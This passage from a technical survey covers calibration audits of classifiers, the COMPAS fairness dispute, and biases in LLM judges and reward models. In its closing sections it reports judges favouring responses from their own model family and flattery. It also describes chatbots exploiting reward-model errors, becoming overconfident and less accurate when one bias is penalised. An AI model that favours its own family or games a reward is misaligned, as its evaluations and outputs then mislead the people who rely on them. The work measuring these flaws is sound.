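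The forecasts changed much more. The earlier study had forecast the effect of a 20% rise in the price of large petrol cars. Its preferred model, a more elaborate mixed logit, implies that their market share would fall by about 12% and that large petrol trucks would gain the most, about 8%. Brathwaite's revised model implies a fall of about 8%, with the largest gains, about 3% each, going to small electric vans and compact natural-gas station wagons. A government considering a tax on large petrol cars would draw opposite conclusions from the two forecasts. The survey can't show which forecast is right, because it recorded what people said they would choose, not what they bought.

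## Audits of trained classifiers against recorded outcomes

Brathwaite could check every input to the 21-coefficient car-choice model by hand. But a classifier that takes photographs or hundreds of features as input can fail on a group that nobody thought to examine. Several audits have looked for such groups by comparing classifiers' predictions with recorded outcomes, such as a new arrest or a death in hospital.

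### An auditor that finds the failing group

Kim and colleagues extended a method by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. They tested whether their auditor, the second model that predicts a classifier's residuals, could find groups that the classifier fails on and that nobody had named. They also used the auditor to correct the classifier. In each round, the auditor searches for a pattern in the residuals among all cases, among those with p(x) above 0.5, and among the rest. The procedure then adjusts p(x) in whichever of these sets has the strongest pattern. The rounds continue until the auditor finds no pattern above a set tolerance.

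Kim and colleagues' main experiment imitated Gender Shades, a 2018 study which found that commercial gender classifiers made far more mistakes on the faces of dark-skinned women. They trained a network on more than 200,000 photographs from the CelebA collection, and it correctly classified 98.4% of test images from the same collection. They then tested it on two other collections. They used 6,880 test images from LFW+a, which has a demographic mix similar to CelebA's. The Gender Shades collection is balanced by gender and skin colour but small, with 855 images for the auditor and 415 for testing. The auditor received a compressed version of each image and no information about race or skin colour.

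In two further experiments, neither the classifier nor the auditor received either of the attributes that define the groups in the table. In the first, a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, using data on 27,145 people for training, 3,017 for the audit and 15,060 for testing. In the second, a network predicted a disease from real UK Biobank records, using 32,000 people for training and 4,000 for the audit. Kim and colleagues made up the disease labels, using a different formula for each combination of age and sex.

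| Task | Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, LFW+a | All | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| | Women | 23.1% | 11.3% |
| | Men | 0.7% | 3.2% |
| | Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% |
| Gender, Gender Shades images | All | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| | Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| | Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| | Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Income | All | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| | Black people | 10.5% | 9.4% |
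| | White people | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| Disease (invented labels) | All | 18.9% | 16.0% |
| | Older women | 36.8% | 26.5% |
| | Younger men | 12.8% | 11.6% |

The overall error rate of 4.1% for LFW+a is inconsistent with the other figures. Women make up 21% of the images, so error rates of 11.3% for women and 3.2% for men imply an overall rate of 4.9%, which is still a small improvement. Mistakes on women fell from about 334 to 163, while mistakes on men rose from about 38 to 174. Kim and colleagues conclude that the correction doesn't significantly affect groups that the classifier already handled well, which is hard to reconcile with the increase in mistakes on men.

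A marginal check would have detected a problem here too, because the Gender Shades test set contains about 185 women and the network classified only about 146 faces as female. But those totals don't show which women the network missed. Comparing the inputs given the outcome helps narrow this down, since about 48% of the actual women had dark skin, compared with 37% of the faces classified as female. The auditor identified dark-skinned women on its own. Its highest-scoring images were all of women in the first round and all of dark-skinned women in the second.

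The income experiment is weaker evidence about hidden groups. White people, the large majority, gained more than Black people, which suggests that the original network had not learned all it could. Kim and colleagues accept that poor initial training may explain some of their results. Retraining can also work better than their correction if the developer has access to the network. On the Gender Shades images, retraining the last two layers on the same 855 images reduced the error for dark-skinned women to 6.8%.

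### Calibration overall and in the worst group

Later work mostly looks for failures of multicalibration. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that is easy to state in terms of residuals. Take one group g, sort its n members by p(x), and find the stretch of neighbouring scores where the residuals add up to the largest total. Then divide by the standard deviation that chance would give the group's total:

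$$K_g = \frac{\max_{i \le j}\left|\sum_{k=i}^{j}\big(y_k - p(x_k)\big)\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(x_k)\,(1-p(x_k))}}.$$

For a calibrated model, K averages about 1.6 in a large group. Multicalibration error is the largest K over all the groups considered. Guy and colleagues generate up to 1,000 groups by splitting the data repeatedly on randomly chosen inputs.

They applied this to a model that predicts whether a Californian household has a tablet computer. The survey covered 134,094 households, and they kept a quarter of them for testing. Before any correction, K for the whole population was about 18. They then recalibrated the model with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the value of a step function fitted by the pool adjacent violators algorithm. K for the whole population fell to 1.3, low enough that an overall calibration check would detect no problem, but K for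 the worst group was still 6.1.

Some of that is due to picking the worst of many groups. If a perfect model had 1,000 large, unrelated groups, the largest K would typically be about 3.8, far below 6.1. In a smaller analysis of 10,680 households in Orange County, the worst group after recalibration had a K of 4.5, which chance would produce about one time in 40 under the same assumptions. This second result is harder to use because the group's definition involves language, sex, whether the survey had filled in a missing answer about telephones, and two columns of sampling weights. Some groups may also have as few as ten households, too few for the calculation to be reliable.

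K measures how strong the evidence of an error is, not how large the error is. It divides by the standard deviation because otherwise the worst group would nearly always be a tiny one with a large chance error. As a result, a small error in a very large group can produce the largest K. In a group of a million people with probabilities near 0.4, a K of 24 corresponds to about 12,000 unexpected labels, or 1.2 per hundred people.

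In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) recalibrated logistic regressions on 11 public data sets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million records. Isotonic regression reduced the average calibration error K for the whole population from 4.7 to 1.5, which is the level of noise, but reduced the average K for the worst group only from 29 to 24. Their own method, also called MCGrad, cut the worst-group error by 56% on average. It fits boosted decision trees to the labels, using the inputs and the existing score, and repeats this on its own output until the loss on held-out data stops improving.

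### Models in use

Tax and colleagues work mostly at Meta, which runs MCGrad on hundreds of its models. Their most useful comparison covers 27 models that serve live traffic and already had Platt scaling, which fits a single logistic curve to the scores and so can't treat groups differently. In live tests, the version with MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of them. For the four models with exact figures, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, rose by 1.4% to 33%.

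On a second platform they compared 120 models with and without MCGrad:

| Change with MCGrad | Share of models that improved | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 88.7% | −1.4% |
| Precision-recall area | 76.7% | +0.3% |
| Overall calibration error | 86.0% | −54% |

A later round with 65 models gave similar medians, but log loss rose by at least 1.75% for the worst tenth. The large fall in calibration error is weak evidence about groups, because Tax and colleagues describe these models as uncalibrated beforehand, and ordinary recalibration might have achieved much of it. The live tests avoid this problem, but MCGrad also gives a model extra training on its inputs, and better predictions could come from that alone.

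It is also unclear how often group-specific correction is needed. Guy and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, found isotonic regression competitive with methods designed for multicalibration. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* reports that logistic recalibration improved calibration overall and across patient subgroups in a New York hospital system. An auditor can find out whether a classifier needs group-specific correction by recalibrating it first and then checking the residuals by group.

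Medical audits usually have far fewer cases than Meta does. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports calibration gaps for predictions of death within 30 days among intensive care patients. The gap was +0.024 for 895 Black patients and −0.030 for 1,826 patients whose race was recorded as other or unknown. If about a tenth of each group died, chance would produce gaps with a standard deviation of at most 0.010 and 0.007, respectively. The gap for patients of other or unknown race would then be more than four standard deviations and would remain significant after correcting for tests on dozens of groups, while the gap for Black patients, at 2.4 standard deviations, would not.

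Checking calibration in very small groups requires a very large data set. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* allows a calibration error of 0.01 in its main analysis, for any combination of group and score band that contains at least 0.1% of patients. Estimating a rate of 30% with a standard error of 0.01 requires 2,100 patients, so if a combination contained only 0.1% of patients, the full data set would have to include 2.1 million.

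Test data also contain less information when cases are correlated. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) checks a deepfake detector's calibration across demographic groups and reports a null result. The test data have many video frames but only 70 people, so the analysis resamples by person to estimate the margin of error. Treating frames as independent would make that margin much too narrow. With only 70 people divided into groups, the null result is weak evidence that the groups are equally well calibrated.

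A group can also pass one check and do less well on a finer one. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, predicted and observed totals agree for Black, white, male and female patients, but the average gap between predicted and observed risk at a given score is 0.015 for Black patients and 0.008 to 0.012 for the others. Guy and colleagues consider this kind of average gap unreliable in finite samples, so the difference may not mean much.

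### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial score that courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It runs from 1 to 10 and doesn't use race as an input. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. It counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

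| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (false-positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again (false-negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |
| Arrested again, among those rated low risk | 35% | 29% |

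ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which developed the score, replied that a higher-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both had their figures right. In the terms used so far, ProPublica compared inputs (here, the scores) given the outcome, and Northpointe compared outcomes given the score.

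Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two comparisons disagree. Let b be a group's base rate, the share who reoffend, and let PPV be the share who reoffend among those rated higher risk. With FPR and FNR for the false-positive and false-negative rates, counting the people in each category gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

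If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. For Black defendants, the formula gives a false-positive rate of 44.9%. With the same PPV and false-negative rate but the white base rate of 39%, it gives 27.5%. Most of the gap in false-positive rates would therefore remain even if the score had the same PPV and false-negative rate in both groups.

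Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without a threshold. They ask for calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both. A short calculation shows the conflict. Call the two shared averages s₁ and s₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so b = b·s₁ + (1 − b)s₀, which rearranges to

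$$b\,(1-s_1) = (1-b)\,s_0.$$

This can hold for two base rates only if they are equal or if prediction is perfect (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only if one of these two cases approximately holds.

### Comparing error rates with the model's own prediction

Suppose a score takes only the values 0.2 and 0.8 and is perfectly calibrated in two groups of 600 people. A court treats anyone who scores above 0.5 as high risk.

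| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with score 0.8 | 300, of whom 240 reoffend | 100, of whom 80 reoffend |
| People with score 0.2 | 300, of whom 60 reoffend | 500, of whom 100 reoffend |
| Base rate | 300/600 = 50% | 180/600 = 30% |
| False-positive rate | 60/300 = 20% | 20/420 = 4.8% |

Nothing is wrong with these probabilities, yet the false-positive rate is four times as high in group A. More of its members have a score of 0.8, and a fifth of people with that score don't reoffend. To check the fit, an auditor should compare each group's rate with the one the model predicts for that group:

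$$\text{predicted FPR} = \frac{\sum_{p(x_i)>0.5}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(1-p(x_i)\big)},$$

where both sums run over the group's members. This gives 20% and 4.8%, so the check passes.

Now suppose only 50 of the 100 people in group B with a score of 0.8 reoffend. The real false-positive rate in group B rises to 50/450, or 11%, while the predicted rate stays at 4.8%. The model overestimates the risk for those 100 people, but the gap between the two groups' real false-positive rates has shrunk from 15 points to 9. Someone who judged the model by that gap would think it had improved.

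ProPublica's counts allow a rough version of this check. COMPAS scores aren't probabilities, but across all 7,214 defendants, 61.4% of those rated higher-risk and 31.2% of those rated low-risk reoffended. Applying these two rates to everyone regardless of race predicts a false-positive rate of 44.5% for Black defendants and 23.1% for white defendants. The observed rates were 44.9% and 23.5%, so the two rates closely reproduce the gap between the groups.

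The same two pooled rates slightly underestimate total rearrests for Black defendants (1,809 predicted, 1,901 observed) and overestimate them for white defendants (1,023 predicted, 966 observed). These gaps are about 3.2 and 2.4 standard deviations. The crude division into two ratings may explain them, since Black defendants probably had higher scores within each rating. Chouldechova found the ten-point score approximately calibrated for both races.

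### Fit and fairness

A well-fitting score can still be unfair. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and calculates how unequal error rates could affect time served. If a higher-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average 0.214 years, or two and a half months, longer than white defendants who would not. ProPublica argued in its reply to Northpointe that a score that is informative and equally accurate for both races may serve judges well but looks very different to a defendant wrongly classified as a future criminal. Kleinberg and colleagues state the principle behind this view, which is that people who don't reoffend have done nothing to warrant higher scores because of their group.

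The case for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a 7 implied a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge would have a reason to take race into account when reading it. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) add an argument about consequences in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proving that a single risk threshold for everyone is the best policy if all detentions are equally bad and all violent crimes are equally harmful. Equal false-positive rates generally require different thresholds for different races.

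In the two-group example, a court could reduce group A's false-positive rate to 4.8% by detaining only about 71 of its 300 people with a score of 0.8. It would release the other 229, about 183 of whom would reoffend, while detaining everyone in group B with the same score. Whether equal error rates justify this depends on how bad it is to detain someone who would not have reoffended, and on whether people with the same risk have a claim to the same treatment. A predictive check can't settle either question, but it can establish whether the difference in error rates comes from wrong probabilities or from different base rates. Better modelling could fix the difference only in the first case.

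### When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

So far the calculations have treated a new arrest as a new crime. Suppose 400 of 1,000 released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, but the police arrest 360 of the reoffenders in the first and 240 in the second. A model trained on arrests will learn probabilities of 0.36 and 0.24. It will pass the marginal check and every check conditional on district, because its simulated labels reproduce the pattern of policing. A model that gave the correct probability of 0.4 in both districts would fail these checks, with average residuals of −0.04 and −0.16.

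More arrest data would make the wrong model look better supported. The auditor needs outside information about how often crimes lead to arrest, or a label that depends less on police activity. ProPublica cites a 2013 study of another risk score, by Canadian researchers, which suggested that this problem might exist in the United States. Record-keeping mistakes also matter. ProPublica matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases.

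Selecting cases by their outcome can distort a check of predicted probabilities while barely changing error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake with date cutoffs had left too many reoffenders in the two-year data. Correcting it lowers the reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. False-positive and false-negative rates barely change because each is calculated within one outcome group, so the groups' relative sizes don't matter. Case-control tests work for the same reason. Comparisons at equal scores do depend on those sizes. If both error rates stay exactly the same, the correction reduces the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffend from 61% to about 52%. An auditor who tested probabilities against the uncorrected data would conclude that a correct model predicted too little reoffending.

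Corbett-Davies and colleagues define the label as whether a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, which nobody observes for defendants who stay in jail. Suppose 100 defendants have identical recorded features and a correct predicted risk of 35%. A judge detains the 50 who seem most dangerous in court, and 10 of the other 50 commit a violent crime. The observed rate is 20%, so the model appears to overestimate the risk by 15 points. Without further assumptions, we can conclude only that between 10 and 60 of the 100 would have committed a violent crime if all had been released.

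Residual checks at each x are valid if the judge's decision depends only on the features in x, plus chance, and defendants at every x have some probability of release. Those released are then representative of others with the same x. But judges usually know more than the recorded features, and we can't tell from the data on released defendants how much that knowledge affected their decisions.

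## Audits of LLM judges and reward models against human preferences

Auditors of LLM judges and reward models rarely face missing outcomes like those in the bail data, because they can ask people which of two responses they prefer. These labels are opinions, and people often disagree. But anyone with a budget can collect more labels for any pair of responses, including pairs edited to test a suspicion.

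### Judge biases as residuals within groups

Researchers have documented that LLM judges tend to favour responses in a certain position, longer responses, and responses written by models from the judge's own family. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) treats each of these biases as a nonzero average residual within some group of comparisons. Here y = 1 if a person preferred the first response, and p(x) is the confidence in the first response that the judge outputs when prompted for it.

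Every comparison has a first and a second response, so position alone doesn't divide the comparisons into groups. The paper therefore names the responses A and B in a fixed order that depends on neither the label nor the judge's score, such as the alphabetical order of the models that wrote them. It then groups comparisons by whether the judge saw A first or second. For length and family, it keeps the order the judge saw. The length groups depend on whether the first response is longer or shorter than the second, and the family groups depend on which of the two responses come from the judge's family.

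Within a group g, the paper splits the comparisons into bands of confidence and takes the largest average residual:

$$\text{bias}_g = \max_{I}\Big|E\big[y-p(x)\,\big|\,x\in g,\ p(x)\in I\big]\Big|.$$

Without the bands, overconfidence at high scores could cancel underconfidence at low ones. The paper estimates the error from data using K, the measure of calibration error from Guy and colleagues.

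An inputs-given-outcome check measures the same error by comparing the inputs of real and simulated cases that have the same outcome. Suppose the judge gives the first response a probability of 0.7 in 1,000 comparisons, and the first response is the longer one in 600 of them. People prefer the first response in 390 of those 600 and in 310 of the other 400, so the average residual is −0.05 where the first response is longer and +0.075 elsewhere. Among the comparisons that the first response won, it was the longer one in 390 of 700 real cases (56%) and would be in 420 of 700 simulated ones (60%). The overall verdict rate can't reveal this error, because the judge predicts 700 wins for the first response and it gets 700. A histogram of the judge's scores can't either, because it has a single bar at 0.7 whatever people prefer.

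Position bias is easier to find. Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge reads both responses in one prompt, so its preference can change when the responses are swapped. Suppose it gives the first response an average win probability of 0.6 across 1,000 randomly ordered comparisons, and people choose the first response half the time. The marginal check then compares 600 predicted wins with about 500 observed wins, a gap of more than six standard deviations. A histogram of scores might reveal the bias without any labels, because the scores of a judge that ignored position would be roughly symmetric around 0.5.

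### Biases that nobody has named

The paper's method, CaLLM, recalibrates the judge with MCGrad, the boosted-tree procedure from Tax and colleagues. MCGrad takes the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two responses differ. To make the summary, CaLLM uses a language model to turn each response into a long vector (an embedding), subtracts one vector from the other, and keeps between 4 and 32 main directions of variation. The trees then search for regions where the residuals don't average to zero, without being given length, position or family as explicit inputs.

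This can correct a bias only as far as the summary captures it. For each confidence band I, the paper proves that the average residual in group g is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,\tau + P(I)\,\big(\lambda\varphi+\psi\chi\big)}{P(g \text{ and } I)}.$$

The proof uses a stand-in for the group, which is any function of the summary that the recalibration method can use. ατ is the error still allowed along this stand-in after recalibration. λ is the part of the judge's error that can't be determined from the summary, and φ is the corresponding part of group membership. The last product multiplies the stand-in's inaccuracy, ψ, by a limit on the error still visible in the summary, χ. Because the terms are products, recalibration can remove a bias even when the group can't be identified from the summary, provided that the judge's error can be. Dividing by P(g and I) makes the guarantee weak for rare groups.

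In general, recalibration cannot remove the product λφ. Suppose the first response is longer in half of all comparisons, and people prefer it 70% of the time when it is longer and 30% when it is shorter. The judge always outputs 0.5, and the summary contains no information about length. The judge is calibrated, so the trees make no correction, yet its residuals average +0.2 in one length group and −0.2 in the other. Here λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5, and dividing their product by the group's share of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.2, which equals the true error. If the auditor adds a column that marks which response is longer, φ and ψ become zero and only the tolerance term remains.

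### Results on five benchmarks

The main experiments use Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. The labels come from 73,900 comparisons on safety-related prompts (PKU), 53,800 votes by Chatbot Arena users, 10,200 votes in a similar collection (PPE), 3,000 comparisons in RewardBench and 709 in MT-Bench. Only RewardBench's labels record manual checks of which answer is correct. The table gives the worst group's error, as a percentage relative to prevalence, on prompts not used to fit the correction. It also includes Platt scaling, which ignores groups, for comparison.

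| Data | Bias | Raw judge | Platt scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM with groups named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | Position | 12.3 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| | Length | 22.5 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Arena | Position | 16.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| | Length | 16.2 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| | Family | 16.1 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| PPE | Position | 15.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| | Length | 16.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| | Family | 15.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
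| RewardBench | Position | 7.4 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| | Length | 13.1 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| | Family | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| MT-Bench | Position | 15.9 | 15.2 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| | Length | 16.2 | 18.5 | 13.5 | 12.3 |
| | Family | 12.0 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 11.6 |

In the Arena data, the raw judge's errors for position and family agree to two decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence if they came from two separate biases. More likely, the worst error in both cases is the error over the whole data set, which an ordinary calibration plot would have found. This also explains why Platt scaling removes about two thirds of the position error.

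Length bias is different, because correcting overall calibration with Platt scaling leaves most of it in place. In the PKU data, Platt scaling reduces the error only from 22.5 to 18.6, and the worst length group still has a K of 24, compared with 7 for the worst position group. CaLLM removes three quarters of the original error without information about which response is longer, and adding the group labels halves the remaining error.

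The paper counts a K below 4.71 as no strong evidence of miscalibration. CaLLM meets this standard in 12 of the 14 cases, and the raw judge in 5. But the standard is lenient, because chance produces a K of 4.71 or more in only one group in 100,000, and a K of 2.5 would be significant at the 5% level for a single group. CaLLM's K for position in the PKU data is 3.9, which chance would produce about once in 2,000 groups. The errors for MT-Bench look large only because the test folds are small, with about 140 comparisons each, and even the raw judge's K there is below 3.

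Accuracy also rose, from 63% to 69% on PKU and from 86% to 93% on RewardBench, while Platt scaling raised it by only one or two points. The trees take a summary of the responses as input and train on human labels, so they can learn what people like in general, as MCGrad could in Meta's live tests. The gains therefore don't show that the three biases had lowered the judge's accuracy by that much.

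### One judge for several chatbots

Developers often calibrate a judge on one chatbot's answers and then use it to compare others. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) test whether the calibration holds for those other chatbots. They fit a rising curve from judge scores to reference labels on one chatbot's answers, then compute the average residual on a small labelled sample of each other chatbot's answers. On 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, the calibration held for a copy of the original chatbot, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. For a version designed to be unhelpful, the residuals averaged −0.31, so the calibrated scores were far too high.

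This is a marginal check on each chatbot, so comparing the average score with the average label would catch the same failure. A histogram of scores alone would miss it, because the error is the difference between scores and labels. The test could also pass a chatbot if the judge overrates its long answers and underrates its short ones by the same amount. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the result measures agreement between two models. Using human labels instead would cost more but require no change to the method.

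### Whether people like the same features

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. They then computed how often a model preferred the response with more of the feature, and how often its verdict differed from the human majority's. They call the second rate miscalibration, but it compares only yes-or-no verdicts and doesn't use p(x).

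Comparing how often judges and people prefer the version with more of a feature is a marginal check on specially built data. The overall rate is informative here, unlike in randomly ordered pairs, because the version with more of the feature always counts as the first response. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) showed a bias towards flattery on this check. They preferred the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Newer judges may behave differently.

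The four reward models passed that check for flattery because they preferred the flattering version about as often as people did. But they did so in different pairs, so the disagreement rate was still substantial. If people and a model each choose flattery in half of 100 pairs, they could agree on every pair or on none. People mostly shared the models' strong preference for list formatting, with disagreement in only about 15% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

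Bharadwaj and colleagues write that an ideal model would have a disagreement rate of zero, but this standard is too strict when each pair has only three votes. If 60% of all people would prefer one version, a majority of three randomly chosen people would favour it only 65% of the time, so even a perfect model would disagree with the recorded majority in 35% of such pairs. This makes the average disagreement rate of 39.4% across all features and models harder to interpret.

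They tried to repair the reward models by fine-tuning them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost. The average gap between the models' and people's preference rates fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but the disagreement rate fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Some of the remaining disagreement is noise in the votes. Still, someone who tracked only the preference rates would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

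In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) test reward models against correct answers instead of people's preferences. They gave five models school maths problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average) and a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). A model unaffected by padding would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both cases. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was padded, although it did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one, perhaps because their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length. A single histogram of all the rewards would mix the two versions and hide these biases. Separate histograms would show that padding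 changes the reward, but not how often it changes which answer scores higher.

In another test, Fein and colleagues added an expression of doubt to the start of answers. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged, and all five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. This is a fault by their standard, but the models may still fit the annotators' preferences. If annotators also prefer confident answers, a reward model that reproduces their preference will pass every predictive check, much as a model of arrests passes when it reproduces the pattern of policing.

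### Observed pairs and edited pairs

The CaLLM experiments use pairs as they occurred in the data, while Bharadwaj, Fein and their colleagues edited theirs. The two designs can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose that in 1,000 observed comparisons, people choose the more accurate response 75% of the time, regardless of length, and the longer response is more accurate in 800 of the 1,000. People then choose the longer response in 800 × 0.75 + 200 × 0.25 = 650 comparisons. A reward model that uses only length and gives the longer response a 0.65 probability of being chosen also predicts 650, so it passes the check on the lengths of winners and losers.

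An auditor can detect this model's error by editing pairs. If the auditor pads a response without changing its accuracy, people are indifferent between the two versions, but the model still predicts a 0.65 probability that they prefer the padded one. The auditor can also detect the error in the observed pairs by looking at accuracy. In the 200 comparisons where the longer response is less accurate, people choose it 25% of the time, but the model predicts 65%.

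Observed pairs show how a feature is associated with preferences in the data's mix of inputs, which matters for whether the model's predictions fit those data. They don't show what the model responds to. The CaLLM paper acknowledges this limit and suggests combining its measure with tests that change the input. Edited pairs show how the model responds to the edit, but the edited text may be something no chatbot would write, and a large response may cause few errors on ordinary inputs.

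Edits also tend to change more than intended. When a language model rewrites an answer to add jargon, it may polish the grammar as well. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem with a method called RATE, in which a model rewrites the answer to add the feature and then rewrites the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so that the same model had written both versions.

In 2,500 observed pairs from their training data where annotators had to choose, responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time, and responses with list formatting beat those without it 65.5% of the time. This may be because good answers contain more technical terms and lists. In the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning, averaged over the five features, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. A model could learn the association from the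 observed pairs and apply it to the edited pairs, where people don't show it on average.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) combines both designs. It starts with 50 observed pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, generates possible explanations for the scores, edits the responses to test each explanation, and discards those that fail. Six potential faults remained, including rewards for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. The method resembles an inputs-given-outcome check, in which an analyst reads the winners before choosing a feature, but it also tests whether the feature changes the score. To show that people would score the edited answers differently, the auditor would also need human labels on the edited pairs.

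None of these studies runs both a marginal check and an inputs-given-outcome check on the same reward model. Two results come closest. In the flattery result, reward models matched the overall human rate but still disagreed with people on individual pairs, and in an LLM judge, length bias remained after Platt scaling. Both results are in the direction the mathematics predicts, but they don't provide an estimate of how often a reward model that passes the marginal check would fail the inputs-given-outcome check.

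### Scores that vary from prompt to prompt

A reward of 1 may be outstanding for one prompt and ordinary for another. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, scored them with a reward model trained on preferences for helpful answers, and plotted each score against its rank among the responses to the same prompt. They call a score calibrated if it equals the share of those responses that score lower, so calibrated scores lie on the plot's diagonal. For most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and the distance varied by prompt.

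Suppose the rewards for two prompts are normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first prompt and 2 for the second. A response with a reward of 1 beats 98% of the other responses to the first prompt and 69% of those to the second. A histogram of all the scores together would hide this difference, and the overall verdict rate would be one half for both prompts. Separate histograms for each prompt would show it.

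But *InfAlign*'s plot contains no human labels, so it doesn't show that this is an error. Answers to a hard factual question may really differ more in quality than answers to a greeting. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two responses' rewards differ by 1, people prefer the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, for every prompt. An auditor can test this using people's choices, sorted by prompt or type of prompt. With only a few choices for each prompt, the auditor would have to pool similar prompts, such as those with a wide spread of rewards.

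Ranks also can't reveal overconfidence. Multiplying every reward by 10 would leave all the ranks the same but raise a predicted preference of 73% to 99.995%. Balashankar and colleagues found that using rank-based scores in training reduces the exploitation of reward errors. They estimate each rank from 100 sampled responses, which by their formula puts all the estimates for a prompt within 0.14 of the true values with 95% probability.

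### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a leading reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the chatbot express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change from their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

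A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a chatbot's answers vary in length and expressed confidence, both normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers contain more hedging. The reward gives 1 point per unit of each. The usual training objective maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. If that penalty has strength 1, the best policy moves the average length and confidence by

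$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Removing the reward for length changes the coefficients to 0 for length and 1 for confidence. Average length then falls to 0.5 below its original value, and average confidence rises by 1, twice the earlier increase, although the reward for confidence is unchanged.

The usual test of such a correction can't detect this. Lamparth and colleagues describe the standard approach as regressing the reward on several features over a fixed set of answers, then subtracting the part due to length. Repeating the regression on the corrected rewards for those same answers gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and the same confidence coefficient as before. The check on length passes by construction, as the marginal check does on the data used to fit a logistic regression.

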